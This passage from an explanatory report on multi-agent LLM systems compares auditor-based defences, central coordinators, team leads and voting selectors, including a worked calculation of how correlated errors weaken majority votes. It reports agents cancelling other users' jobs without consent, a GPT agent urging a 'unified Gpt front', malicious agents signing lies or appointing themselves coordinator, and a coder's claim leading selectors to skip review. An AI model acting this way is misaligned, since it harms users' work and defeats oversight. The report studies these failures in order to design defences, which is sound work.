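These checks caught four of the 13 attacks while the team was still working, including the rewritten task and the self-appointed coordinator, and added negligible time. However, when a message fails a check, either the sender or the receiver could be at fault, so the system attributes the fault to both.

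The other nine attacks don't break the signing rules, since a malicious agent can sign a lie. To detect them, a model acting as auditor reads the record after the task and names a culprit. In 98 percent of cases across all 13 attacks, the agents the defence blamed included the malicious one. The auditor did worst on false intermediate results, where it named the right agent 83 percent of the time.

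The auditor's instructions stated that exactly one agent was malicious, which made its job easier because it never had to decide whether an attack had happened. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent. The defence also assumes that malicious agents don't work together, and the auditor can't retrieve leaked information. The user still has to trust the auditor, so some central authority remains even though the auditor doesn't route any work.

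### When each user has a separate agent

Groups without a central agent can do badly even when nobody is attacking them. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), simulated groups sharing a resource achieved 55.4 percent higher welfare on average when they elected leaders than when they had none.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that worked for different users but shared a budget, a calendar, an order or a queue. In 77 scenarios, they compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The teams got worse results for the group in all four settings.

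In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for running AI models. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead often cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent.

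The comparison doesn't show that central control alone made the difference. The coordinator received every user's request in one context, so it had more information as well as more power. No attacker took over the coordinator, so the results are more about effectiveness than security.

Another experiment helps separate the effects of information and control. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead to the groups sharing a budget, while each user kept a separate agent. Results improved at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. This suggests that the teams had mainly lacked an agent to set priorities. The lead was also instructed not to divide the budget equally, which may explain some of the improvement.

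Leads were less useful elsewhere. In the hardest version of a software release task, four agents needed the same testing machine and didn't have time to finish all their work. Adding a lead without guidance reduced the Opus 5 team's result from 65 to 38 percent of the best possible score. Giving all the agents the release manager's order of priority, with no lead, raised it to 97 percent.

In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that completed the purchase had usually been sent the request, but it often acted before the message entered its context. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases without any changes, 45.5 percent succeeded. Letting only a lead agent complete the purchase made almost no difference, at 47.4 percent. Having the software block the purchase until the agent had read its messages helped more, with 73.1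 percent succeeding.

### Making several selectors agree

The developer could keep a central selector but replace it with three that vote. Suppose each selector fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority fails only when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If three selectors each fail 5 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority fails about 0.7 percent of the time, or on one choice in 138 instead of one in 20. If they share a model and always fail together, the majority still fails 5 percent of the time, and the team pays for two extra selectors without gaining any reliability.

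Most cases will fall somewhere between. Let s be the share of choices on which the three behave as a single selector, and suppose they are independent the rest of the time. The failure rate is then:

s × 5% + (1 − s) × 0.725%

If s is one half, the majority fails 2.9 percent of the time. In this simple model, s is also the correlation between the selectors' errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among three language-model trading signals, so together they were equivalent to about 1.03 independent voters. A majority of three selectors with that correlation would fail 4.8 percent of the time.

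Using different models may not make their errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that votes beat the average member of a group but not the best one. These studies tested how well models answer questions, not how well they choose agents, but they suggest that a developer with one clearly better selector should compare it with a vote before adding others.

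Adding voters has limited value too. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that no number of voters can remove errors in situations where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The developer also has to decide how many selectors must agree. Requiring more approvals makes misuse harder but obstruction easier. Suppose three independent selectors approve or reject a proposed next agent, each with a 5 percent error rate. If all three must approve, they let through about one in 8,000 bad choices but block 14 percent of good ones. An attacker who controls one selector can't approve anything alone but can stop all work.

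*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) used 174,384 votes from 28 models to study how many approvals a committee should require. Setting that number by how harmful each kind of mistake would be, instead of always using a majority, reduced the loss by about 13 percent. A team might therefore require unanimity before running an agent that can make payments, but only a majority before running one that searches the web.

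Electing a leader would require fewer votes than having agents vote on every turn, but it creates other problems. In a transcript from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a GPT agent switched its vote to another GPT agent and urged a third to join them in "a unified Gpt front". *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) warns that a series of malicious leaders can force a team to hold repeated, resource-intensive elections.

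When several selectors vote on who acts next, one agent may still control what they all read. In the online shop, three selectors might all read the coder's claim that the change is ready to publish and agree to skip the reviewer, even if they run on different models. A selector that received only a list of the agents that had already run would not see that claim. But ordinary code could check the same list for the reviewer's name with very little computation.
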